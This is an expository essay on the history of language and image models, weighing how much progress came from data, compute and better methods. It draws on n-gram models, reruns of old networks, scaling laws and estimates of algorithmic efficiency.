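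An n-gram model needs a rule for sequences it has no count for, because a probability of zero would rule out every sentence that contains one. The best rule in use was Kneser–Ney smoothing. The lecture slides *Language Models* (Boyd-Graber, 2011) explain its main idea with "Angeles", a frequent word that only follows "Los". If the model fell back on the plain frequency of single words, it would treat "Angeles" as a likely guess almost anywhere. Kneser–Ney smoothing instead counts how many *different* words a word has followed, which for "Angeles" is one.

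Working this out for trillions of words took a lot of computation, so *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) introduced a cruder rule named Stupid Backoff. If a five-word sequence is missing, the program drops the first word, looks up the remaining four, and multiplies the result by a penalty. A patent application by Brants and colleagues (2008) gives 0.4 as an example of the penalty. Suppose a program has to score "tea" after "she poured him some". The five-word and four-word sequences are missing, but "him some" occurs 100 times and "tea" follows it twice. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0032. The scores for all possible next words don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities.

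Brants and colleagues used Stupid Backoff to train on up to two trillion tokens and store up to 300 billion n-grams. Kneser–Ney smoothing, a more sophisticated technique, was better on small collections, but Lin and Dyer point out that the simpler Stupid Backoff overtook it because it could be trained on far more text.

More text improved translation, but the gains shrank as the text grew. In Google's Arabic-to-English tests, each doubling of general web text added only about 0.15 BLEU points, much less than doubling smaller, better-matched collections had added. At that rate, another three points would have taken 20 doublings, or about a million times as much text as Google had.

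Working outside Google, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen built n-gram models from a public copy of billions of web pages in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (2014). Much of the text was not prose. The line "Add to" occurred 1.4 billion times, and removing repeated lines eliminated about 80% of the English text. That left 975 billion tokens, and by then better software let them use full Kneser–Ney smoothing on all of it. They estimated a model from 535 billion tokens in 8.2 days on a single machine, so compute was no longer the obstacle for n-gram models.

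Adding the new models to strong translation systems raised scores as follows:

| Translation | Before | With web-scale n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| English to Czech | 21.5 | 22.1 |
| Hindi to English | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| English to Russian | 28.7 | 29.9 |
| English to Hindi | 11.1 | 12.5 |

Buck and colleagues also varied the amount of text for English-to-Spanish translation. On sentences from 2013, the first 50 million lines of web text added 0.6 points, and increasing the text 26-fold added another 0.5. The total gain was larger on sentences from 2012, at 1.9 points, but they could not rule out that the crawled pages contained some of the test sentences.

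In 2014, adding about 50 billion words of German web text improved English-to-German translation by half a point. Two years later, the Edinburgh group's neural system scored 2.6 points higher than the group's best statistical system. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but changing the method clearly helped more than adding the text.

Even among n-gram models, more text did not always give better predictions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts new text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On English news, Buck and colleagues' web model had a perplexity of 59, compared with 94 for all their smaller, cleaner collections combined. On French news, the cleaner collections did better, with a perplexity of 62 compared with 66 for the web model.

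These models helped other programs choose between candidate sentences, but none could answer a question, summarise an article or write a coherent paragraph. A five-gram model predicts each word from only the previous four. In "The keys to the cabinet in the old hallway ___ missing", those four words are "in the old hallway", and the counts will favour "is". A longer window would include "keys", but a nine-word sequence is so rare that even the whole web may contain no example of it. The old method was given more text than GPT-3 would later use but remained a component of other systems, so the sufficiency claim clearly fails for data.

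### Words as lists of numbers

An n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols. If the training text contains "the cat is walking in the bedroom" a thousand times, the counts for "the dog is walking in the bedroom" do not change. A human reader assumes that what is true of cats in bedrooms is probably true of dogs.

Yoshua Bengio, Réjean Ducharme, Pascal Vincent and Christian Jauvin built a model with this property and described it in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their network first replaces each word with a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which backpropagation adjusts along with the other weights. The lists for the last few words go into a hidden layer, and the output layer gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

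A simplified example with two numbers per word shows how training on one word also changes predictions for others. Suppose "cat" has the list (0.9, 0.1), "dog" has (0.8, 0.2) and "Tuesday" has (−0.7, 0.6), and the network scores "sleeps" as the next word by taking twice the first number minus the second. The scores are 1.7 after "cat", 1.4 after "dog" and −2.0 after "Tuesday". If training on "the cat sleeps" raises the first multiplier from 2 to 2.2, the score after "dog" also rises, from 1.4 to 1.56, while the score after "Tuesday" falls. Training pushes the lists for "cat" and "dog" in similar directions because the two words occur in similar sentences, so nobody has to tell the program that cats resemble dogs.

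This makes sparsity less of a problem, because the number of weights grows only in proportion to the vocabulary, while the number of possible five-word sequences grows with its fifth power. For 50,000 words with 100 numbers each, the table holds 5 million numbers, and each sentence that contains "cat" helps adjust the same 100.

On a corpus of about a million words, Bengio's network had a perplexity about 24% lower than the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of news, it was about 8% lower. Five passes through the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors, mainly because the network, like the translation models of 2014, had to score every word in its vocabulary at every step. At that speed, a single pass through the two trillion words Google used in 2007 would have taken more than 1,600 years.

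In the mid-2000s, the method that could use all the text could not generalise from it, while the neural model could generalise but could not process that much text. The idea behind the neural model was public and Google had the corpus, but there was too little compute to train the model on it, at least at first. The model was also limited to a window of a few words, and researchers did not yet have attention, or LSTMs that they could train at scale for language.

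A comparison at Google shows what happens if the text grows and the network doesn't. Chelba reports these perplexities:

| Training text | Kneser–Ney n-gram model | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion words, standard benchmark | 67.6 | 51.3 |
| 10 billion words of queries | 114.5 | 111.1 |
| 100 billion words of queries | 87.9 | 101.0 |

The network easily beat the n-gram model on the benchmark, where sentences are long enough for earlier words to matter. On short queries its lead was small, and with 100 billion words of text it fell behind. The n-gram model had grown from 4.1 to 24.5 billion entries because the larger text contained more word sequences to count, while the network had stayed at 4.1 billion weights. A network benefits from more text only if someone also makes it larger, and the computation required then rises with both the amount of text and the network's size.

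### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 changed

OpenAI's GPT models are Transformers trained to predict the next token, the same task n-gram models perform. The first GPT, in 2018, had 117 million weights and learned from several thousand unpublished books. To make it answer questions or compare sentences, OpenAI still had to train it further on labelled examples of each task.

GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and could use the previous 1,024 tokens instead of the previous four words. OpenAI collected the model's training text from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so human readers had in effect selected the pages. The 8 million documents contained 40 gigabytes of text, or very roughly 8 billion words, which is less than a hundredth of what Brants and colleagues had used twelve years earlier.

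GPT-2 learned from this smaller collection to do things that no n-gram model had done. It wrote several coherent paragraphs in a row and attempted tasks it had not been specifically trained for. When a prompt ended with "TL;DR:", which internet users put before a summary, it produced a rough summary. It also translated French into English, though poorly (its BLEU score was 11.5), after training on text that contained only about 10 megabytes of French.

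Google, at least, had more than enough text to train GPT-2 in 2005, although a reader responding to dynomight doubted that anyone could have found it. The announcement of Google's trillion-word collection, reposted by KDnuggets (2006), describes it as the product of three successive tenfold increases. Google may still have lacked upvotes to help it identify the good pages.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training text. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 300 times as many as GPT-2's. Most of its text came from the same public web crawl that Buck and colleagues had used, but OpenAI kept only about 1% of the raw material, partly by training a filter to prefer pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. A user could now put a few worked examples into the prompt, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern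 without any change to its weights. With such examples, it scored 39.2 on French-to-English translation.

For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI also trained eight networks of the same general design, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. Given examples in the prompt, the smallest network answered 7% of the questions in a trivia test correctly and the largest answered 71%. Because the amount of text was the same, the improvement came from the size of the networks, and therefore from the compute needed to train them.

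GPT-3 did more than look up longer phrases. It solved about 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the test problems and found 17, so an n-gram model could have answered only those.

Raw web text still did not produce a useful assistant. GPT-3 continued a prompt in whatever way seemed likely, so it might follow one question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of it further on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of the model's answers. People then preferred the output of a further-trained version with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra data covered only tens of thousands of prompts, compared with the 300 billion tokens of text used to train GPT-3, but the web did not supply data of this kind.

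### A modern n-gram model

The n-gram models of 2007 and 2014 stopped at five words and had less text than today's networks, so they may not have been a fair test. *Infini-gram* (2024), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, removed both limits. It indexed 5 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Brants and colleagues used, and let n be as large as the text allows.

The program keeps a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there, because storing counts for sequences of every length would be impossible. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a search that halves the list at each step finds them in a fraction of a second. To predict the next token, the program takes the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs anywhere in the collection and counts which tokens followed it there.

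In tests on human writing, this method predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary five-gram model. When at least 16 preceding tokens matched, it was right more than 75% of the time. Combining its predictions with a neural model's also lowered the neural model's perplexity considerably. So researchers had not gotten all they could from counting by 2014, and getting more required a better index as well as more text.

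But when Liu and colleagues used the method to help a neural model generate text, it sometimes proposed completely irrelevant words and led the model off the subject. Long matches often come from text repeated word for word across the web, such as quotations and licence notices. When a writer says something new, the longest match may be only two or three words, so the program has about as little context to predict from as n-gram models had in the 1990s.

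Set side by side, the training collections bear little relation to what the systems could do:

| System | Year | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Google's n-gram model | 2007 | up to 2 trillion tokens |
| N-gram model of Buck and colleagues | 2014 | 975 billion tokens |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | roughly 8 billion words |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion tokens |
| Infini-gram | 2024 | 5 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion tokens |
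| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 28.5 trillion tokens |

Developers of neural models have kept adding training text, and they probably would not pay for the extra training if it did not help. Scaling laws, discussed later, address how much it helps compared with larger networks and better methods. The leading American companies no longer publish their figures, so the last two rows come from Chinese developers who release their models' weights. Not all of this text comes from web pages any more. For Qwen3, Alibaba used one earlier model to extract text from scanned documents and others to write new training material in mathematics and programming.

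## What happens when old methods are given modern data and computers?

The n-gram model that Liu and colleagues built on 5 trillion tokens was a rerun, meaning a trial of an old method with far more data and better machines than its inventors had. Reruns are the most direct test of the sufficiency claim, but researchers usually build some later know-how into them. A rerun is therefore evidence for sufficiency only to the extent that its method is really old.

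### The 1989 digit network on a laptop

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt the network that LeCun trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 grey images of 16 by 16 pixels. Going through the images 23 times took three days on LeCun's workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, without using its graphics processor. The whole run takes about 64 billion operations. A large data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop because the network is tiny and processes one image at a time. *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), from Chameleon, a shared computing facility for researchers, turns the exercise into a set of lessons for students.

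Karpathy could not reproduce the 1989 experiment exactly. The original images seem to be lost, so he drew digits at random from MNIST and shrank them. He had to guess the formula for the starting weights, which had probably lost some symbols in the surviving file, and the wiring between two of the layers, which the 1989 paper leaves out. He also used plain gradient descent where LeCun had used a more elaborate rule. Although the network was very small and he copied it carefully, his results differed from the original: his version got 82 of 2,007 test images wrong, against about 100 in 1989.

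Karpathy then added later techniques one after another, keeping the images and the size of the network the same:

| Technique added | Passes through the images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 1989 method) | 23 | 82 |
| An error measure designed for choosing among classes | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a training rule that adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting images at random by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
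| Dropout, together with ReLU | 80 | 32 |

Most of the improvement to the 1989 method came from the shifted images and dropout, which both reduce overfitting. Neither extra passes alone nor ReLU alone helped much.

He also tried the opposite, leaving the method alone and giving it 50,000 images, about seven times as many. With those results, all four combinations are available for a real network:

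| Test errors | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 method** | 82 | 54 |
| **Modern techniques** | 32 | 24 |

The later ideas removed 50 errors and the extra data only 28, which is surprising if the 1989 network mainly lacked data. Their benefits also overlapped: once the modern techniques were in place, seven times the data removed only 8 more errors. This is probably because shifted images, dropout and more images all reduce overfitting. In the invented birdsong example, by contrast, method and ingredients together did more than the sum of their separate effects.

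The modern techniques also added less computing time than the larger dataset did. They nearly quadrupled the training time, so LeCun's workstation would have needed almost 12 days instead of three. The run with more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images. That is 30 times as many image presentations as in 1989, and would have taken about three months on the same workstation. A laboratory that knew about dropout in 1989 could therefore have used it within a month, but it would have had trouble training on 50,000 labelled digits.

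A count of 82 errors would typically change by about nine with a different random sample of test digits, so the rise from 82 to 87 is no evidence of a real difference, and the fall from 32 to 24 may also be chance. Karpathy also checked each change against the same test images, which makes the final error counts slightly too low. The fall from 82 to 32 is far too large for either effect to explain.

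After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A miniature Transformer for images did worse than the old design with about the same number of weights. Many other inventions from the next 33 years only matter in much larger networks, such as skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that corrections have a direct path back. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. Cireşan's network, which was much larger but even simpler in kind, had already reached an error rate of 0.35% on full-size digits, while Karpathy's best result was 1.25%.

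### Convolutional networks at the scale of billions of images

Karpathy's rerun gives little evidence about what happens when the network grows. That question came up in image recognition around 2020, when the vision transformer began to displace the convolutional network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Many researchers thought that convolutional networks worked well on small and medium datasets but could not match vision transformers on web-scale ones.

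Early evidence seemed to support this. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared vision transformers with ResNets, a 2015 type of convolutional network with skip connections. When both were trained on the same 300 million images, the transformers needed about a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same performance.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, repeated the comparison with a newer convolutional design, the NFNet. They trained NFNets of several sizes on about 4 billion labelled images, changing nothing in the design and tuning only simple settings such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Then they trained each network a little further on ImageNet and measured how often its first guess was right. The transformers' results come from earlier papers, and Smith's group estimated what their training would have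 cost on the same kind of chip, Google's TPU-v4:

| Network | Type | Training before ImageNet, in core hours | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the final stage of training raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. Without the billions of extra images, the best NFNet had reached 86.8%. So the extra data and the compute to use it added more than three points, while the choice between two very different designs made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat favours the NFNets, because they were designed for this chip and run less well on others.

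This is weak evidence for sufficiency because the method was recent. The idea of a convolutional network goes back to Fukushima, but the NFNet appeared at the same time as the first vision transformers. The old ResNets had needed two to four times as much compute as the transformers to perform equally well, while the new convolutional networks matched the transformers. This suggests that about five years of redesign reduced the compute needed by roughly that factor. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports a similar result on a smaller scale, with a redesigned convolutional network that equalled or beat transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset.

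Design also still mattered among the newest networks. *CoAtNet* (2021) mixed convolution with attention, and one version almost matched the best NFNet of the time using the same 300 million images and half the training time. But a factor of two is small compared with the range of compute that Smith and colleagues covered, where the largest budget was 275 times the smallest.

They concluded that compute and data are the most important factors for a "sensibly designed" model, which a footnote defines as one that can represent complicated functions and whose corrections stay stable as they pass back through its layers. LeCun's networks of the 1980s and 1990s would not have met the second condition if simply extended to dozens of layers. ReLU, better starting weights, skip connections and normalisation largely serve to keep the corrections stable. So the conclusion applies to methods that already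 include the main lessons of the stall.

### A network that knows nothing about pictures

The multilayer perceptron, the fully connected network that Cireşan's group used for digits, is a much older design with no built-in assumptions about images. If the pixels of every picture were scrambled in the same way, it would learn just as well, whereas a convolutional network would fail badly. This makes it a good test of whether data and compute can make up for missing ideas.

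Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, first trained such networks on standard datasets alone, then on about 12 million ImageNet pictures followed by a short round of training on the target dataset. They shrank the large pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and used a single GPU. At the speed they report, 800 passes through the 12 million pictures took their largest network about four days. Accuracy in percent came out as follows:

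| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, target dataset only | 75.4 | 31.7 |
| Larger perceptron, 12 million pictures first | 94.2 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaging its answers over 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5 | 51.5 |
| Small ResNet, target dataset only | 93.2 | 69.7 |

Scale made up for the perceptron's crude design on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. There, the perceptron was trained on ten times as many pictures as the ResNet and still scored 18 points lower, although part of the gap comes from its smaller, blurrier input. Bachmann and colleagues did not scale up to the billions of images used for the largest vision models, so their results don't show whether the perceptron would eventually catch up.

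The perceptron's error fell along a fairly regular curve as compute grew. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with a hundred categories, it took about 16 times the compute to halve the part of the error that more compute can remove. The usual advice for Transformers is to increase the size of the network and the number of examples at the same rate. A perceptron needs the number of examples to grow faster, because it has to learn from data what a convolutional network has built in. With ten times the compute, it does best if it grows 2.2 times larger and gets 4.5 times as many examples.

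An idea about how to use data again helped more than extra data. A network scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10 when it had first trained on 12 million unaltered pictures. The same network scored 75.4% when it had trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, which the program flipped, cropped and blended at random.

The perceptron was also newer than its name suggests. Bachmann and colleagues found that even the plainest design needed layer normalisation, a 2016 technique that rescales each layer's values, to train reliably at all sizes. Their better version also had skip connections and a smoother relative of ReLU. They trained it with an optimizer published in 2023, and switching to the more common Adam made the results worse. Without the skip connections and the wider inner layers that came with them, halving the removable error on CIFAR-100 would have taken about 23 times the compute instead of 16.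 The modern parts therefore changed both the network's starting point and how much it gained from scale.

### The LSTM returns

After 2017, the Transformer replaced the LSTM, which dates from 1997, in language processing. Because an LSTM's gates depend partly on its own previous output, it has to process text one word at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle.

In *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), Feng, Tung and colleagues removed the obstacle by changing the LSTM's design. In their minimal LSTM, the gates depend only on the current word, so the program can calculate all of them in advance. The remaining memory updates are simple enough that a computer can merge neighbouring ones. Suppose one step multiplies the memory by 0.9 and adds 2, and the next multiplies it by 0.5 and adds 1. Together they multiply it by 0.45 and add 2. By merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, the computer can process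 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. At that length, a training step ran more than 1,300 times faster than with the ordinary LSTM. The comparison used plain versions of both, however, and the optimised LSTMs in standard software are faster than the plain one.

They also dropped the output gate and the hyperbolic tangents. Within a single layer, what the simplified network remembered could no longer depend on what it had already read. On a test of recalling 16 symbols scattered among thousands of irrelevant ones, one layer was right 38% of the time. Three layers were right 96% of the time, because the later layers work on summaries from the earlier ones.

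On language, Feng and colleagues found that their minimal LSTM predicted Shakespeare's text, letter by letter, about as well as a Transformer, with a test loss of 1.555 against 1.547 (lower is better). But the training text was only about a million characters, and Banko and Brill had already shown that rankings of methods at such a size can be badly misleading. Feng's group expected the result to hold at larger scale but had only older GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory.

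Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran the large test a year later in *ParaRNN*. They kept the gates' dependence on earlier output and found another way to do the work in parallel. Their program guesses the memory at every position, checks how far each guess is from what the update rule would produce, and corrects all the guesses together. Each correction is a chain of simple updates like Feng's, so a GPU can merge them. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than processing one word at a time.

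They trained an LSTM, a GRU (the LSTM's simpler relative from 2014) and a Transformer at four sizes, each time on the same text for all three. The perplexities were:

| Approximate number of weights | LSTM | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 18.40 | 18.56 | 17.00 |
| 1.4 billion | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.90 |
| 2.9 billion | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.97 |
| 6.8 billion | 9.16 | 9.19 | 9.55 |

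The LSTM started behind the Transformer but overtook it as the networks grew. A comparison at the smallest size alone would have suggested that the old design was worse. But the LSTM's lead at the largest size was modest, and each training step took it 37% longer than the Transformer. The Transformer also did better on some tests of reading and common sense. Mamba2, a recurrent network from 2024 designed for parallel training, beat both with a perplexity of 8.62.

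Danieli and colleagues also heavily modified this LSTM. To reduce the computation needed for the corrections, they made each memory cell depend only on its own past and used other layers to mix the cells. The rest of the network came from a modern Transformer, with a convolution and a normalisation layer taken from Mamba. They set the starting weights by recent rules and capped some of the weights so that the memory would not overflow on long texts. They kept the gated memory from 1997, and it worked well at a scale nobody could have tried then.

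The merging trick is older than the LSTM. Danny Hillis, who built the Connection Machine, described it with Guy Steele in 1986. Researchers therefore had one of the main techniques for parallel training, but for decades nobody used it to train networks like these on a large amount of text.

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (June 2026) instead replaces the old training rule, so that corrections no longer have to pass back through every word. A Transformer first learns to condense everything read so far into a short summary that is useful for predicting what follows. The recurrent network then only has to learn to turn one summary plus the next word into the next summary. After a final round of training on its own summaries, it beat conventionally trained networks in every setting of five artificial tasks, and did better on simple children's stories and on drawings read pixel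 by pixel. The experiments are small, but they suggest that the usual training rule, which more compute would not have changed, kept gated networks from doing all they could.

### How old is the old method?

None of the large reruns used an old method unchanged. The changes were justified, since an unchanged method often trains unstably or leaves the GPU idle. The strict claim that old methods need only modern data and compute is therefore false in most of these cases. But the reruns of convolutional and recurrent networks strongly support the looser claim that the core of an old method does very well with modern data and compute after a few modern repairs.

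How much the repairs matter for the history depends on whether researchers could have found them earlier. Shifting a digit by one pixel didn't require a large computer, and LeCun's group could have tried it with an afternoon of programming and a week of training. Layer normalisation and skip connections fix problems that appear mainly in large, deep networks, so researchers with small machines had little reason to look for them.

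Modern know-how can also bias a comparison *against* the old method, because researchers tend to tune their own invention more carefully than its rival. Smith and colleagues complain that many papers on vision transformers compared them only with weak convolutional networks, usually the original ResNet. Sennrich and Zhang had already shown in translation how much the settings can change such a comparison.

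Choosing a fair version of an old method takes modern knowledge. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used a plain LSTM as a baseline. It started from a well-tuned 2017 recipe, switched off dropout because large text collections make overfitting less of a worry, retuned the learning rates, and used one layer because two did worse at every size. These choices are sensible, but nobody in 1997 could have known to make them. The paper also worked in the other direction by building a "Retro Transformer", a current Transformer with four of its parts put back to roughly their early form. As with AlexNet's ablations, working backwards from a system that works makes it clear which later ideas the experiment has removed.

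## How much of the improvement is owed to compute, to data and to ideas?

Karpathy's digit network made 82 test errors in its 1989 form. Modern techniques alone reduced that to 32, more images alone reduced it to 54, and both together reduced it to 24. How the 58 errors removed are divided between techniques and images depends on which is added first. If the techniques come first, they remove 50 errors and the images remove 8. If the images come first, they remove 28 and the techniques remove 30.

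A Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's earnings among its members, is a member's average contribution over every possible order of adding the members. The techniques get credit for (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 errors and the images for (28 + 8) / 2 = 18, or 69% and 31%. With three ingredients, there are six orders to average.

These shares always add up to the total, but they hold only for one pair of end points. If the number of images had grown seventyfold instead of sevenfold, their share would probably have been larger, even with the same techniques. Filling in the table for a whole field would mean training the networks of 2012 with the compute of 2023, so researchers instead fit a formula to existing systems and use it to estimate the missing cells.

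### Scaling laws and the value of a better method

The formula is usually a scaling law, which predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. The simplest kind is

error = E + a / C^α,

where C is the compute and the other three numbers come from fitting the curve to results. E is the irreducible error. It remains however large the computer is, because even a perfect model cannot know which word a writer will choose next. The exponent α says how fast the rest shrinks. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible error, and removing half of it takes about a thousand times the compute. The perceptrons that Bachmann and colleagues trained on pictures needed only 16 times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25.

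Two scaling laws for Transformers led to different advice about how to spend compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger network. With ten times the compute, the network should grow about 5.4 times and the text only 1.9 times. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Their law, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives it, is

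loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the middle term is 0.06 and the last one 0.25, so the network was far too large for its text. By this formula, a smaller network with more text would have done as well with about a third of the compute. (The law was fitted to DeepMind's own text, so for GPT-3 the result is rough.) OpenAI lacked neither chips nor a network design here. It lacked a fact about how to divide a budget.

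The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose the reducible error is a/C^α for the old method and b/C^β for the new one. The new method matches an old run of size C with a smaller amount of compute, C′, for which b/C′^β = a/C^α. Solving this gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β), and dividing C by C′ gives

gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

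When the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at any amount of compute. When β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If α is 0.05 and β is 0.1, and the two methods perform equally well with 10¹⁵ operations, the gain grows with the square root of compute. It is 10 for a run of the old method with 10¹⁷ operations and 1,000 for one with 10²¹. For one with 10¹³ it is 0.1, which means the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old. Two groups that tested the same invention with different amounts of compute could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its value.

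### Image recognition after AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the gain without a formula, by training well-known image networks on ImageNet until each matched AlexNet's accuracy and counting the operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed about a quarter of AlexNet's compute. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as much compute on each. In the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet, Moore's law made hardware about 11 times as efficient.

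Small choices change the result a lot. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would have lowered the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Many of the newer networks first matched AlexNet after exactly 31 passes, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate. A smoother schedule often made them look two to four times as efficient.

For translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer of 2017 matched Sutskever's network of 2014 with 61 times less compute.

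Both figures start from the networks that ended the stalls, so they leave out the ideas that matter most for explaining the stalls. The baseline already includes whatever dropout and ReLU contributed to AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think the progress that first makes something possible is usually larger than the efficiency gains that follow, and that 44 may therefore be a strong underestimate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to divide the credit. They fitted a formula to more than a hundred image networks. In it, accuracy depends on compute and on the number of training images, and both become more effective with each calendar year, which stands in for better ideas. Shapley values then gave these shares:

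| From | To | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 (2016) | ViT-e (2022) | 30% | 42% | 28% |

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), a summary of the same work, rounds the overall split to 45% for compute, 45% for methods and 10% for data. But the table shows that the split depends on the years chosen. Soon after AlexNet, researchers were redesigning networks while the ImageNet collection stayed the same. Later, companies could afford hundreds of millions of extra images and the compute to use them.

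The answer also depends on the target accuracy. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the compute needed to get 60% of first guesses right halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to get 88% right halved in less than one month. An old method with enough compute can reach an easy target but may never reach a hard one, in which case nearly all the improvement is credited to ideas.

### The 22,000-fold estimate for language

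Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar approach to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla law and multiplied the numbers of weights and tokens by factors that grow with the year of publication. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

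At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so 2023 models had, in effect, about 22 billion times the compute of 2014 models. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

By Shapley values, larger networks and more text account for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better methods for the rest. As with images, the share due to methods falls over time, from 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to 7% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. The estimated gain from the Transformer alone is 7.2-fold, but the data are consistent with anything from 3-fold to 46-fold.

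The fit assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this assumption can bias the estimate. Suppose a laboratory with better methods can take the lead with a modest amount of text, while its rivals need far more to keep up. A statistician who knows only the budgets and dates will find that heavy users of text do no better than the others, conclude that text helps little, and attribute the improvement to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also use the most text, the statistician will overestimate how much text helps and underestimate the improvement over time. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true improvement was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% in a case of the first kind and 16.5% in a case of the second.

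Whitfill suspects that the first kind of error affected the 22,000 figure. Experiments that hold the method fixed put the exponent for text at about 0.37, whereas the fit by Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.04. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimate may be about nine times too high. Because progress compounds, at a ninth of the rate the gain over the nine years would be about 3 instead of 22,000.

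A gain of 3 is too low to believe, since even tiny Transformers beat LSTMs by more than that in direct tests. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho called this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill's comparison is a first pass and covers only the part of the formula that deals with text, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the size of the models in their data. Even so, the objection shows how little such fits can establish.

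### Two changes that depend on scale

An experiment avoids the problem because the experimenter chooses how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first published in November 2025 and later revised, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain.

They began with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million weights, replacing one modern part at a time with its predecessor:

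| Modern part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the values before each step inside a layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| A newer way of marking each word's position in the text (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer non-linearity (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Together, all the changes Gundlach's group tested improved efficiency less than tenfold, and multiplying the separate gains would overstate their combined effect. When the group put four old parts back at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted from the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the original because the parts around it don't fit, so the test would make the modern engine look better than it is.

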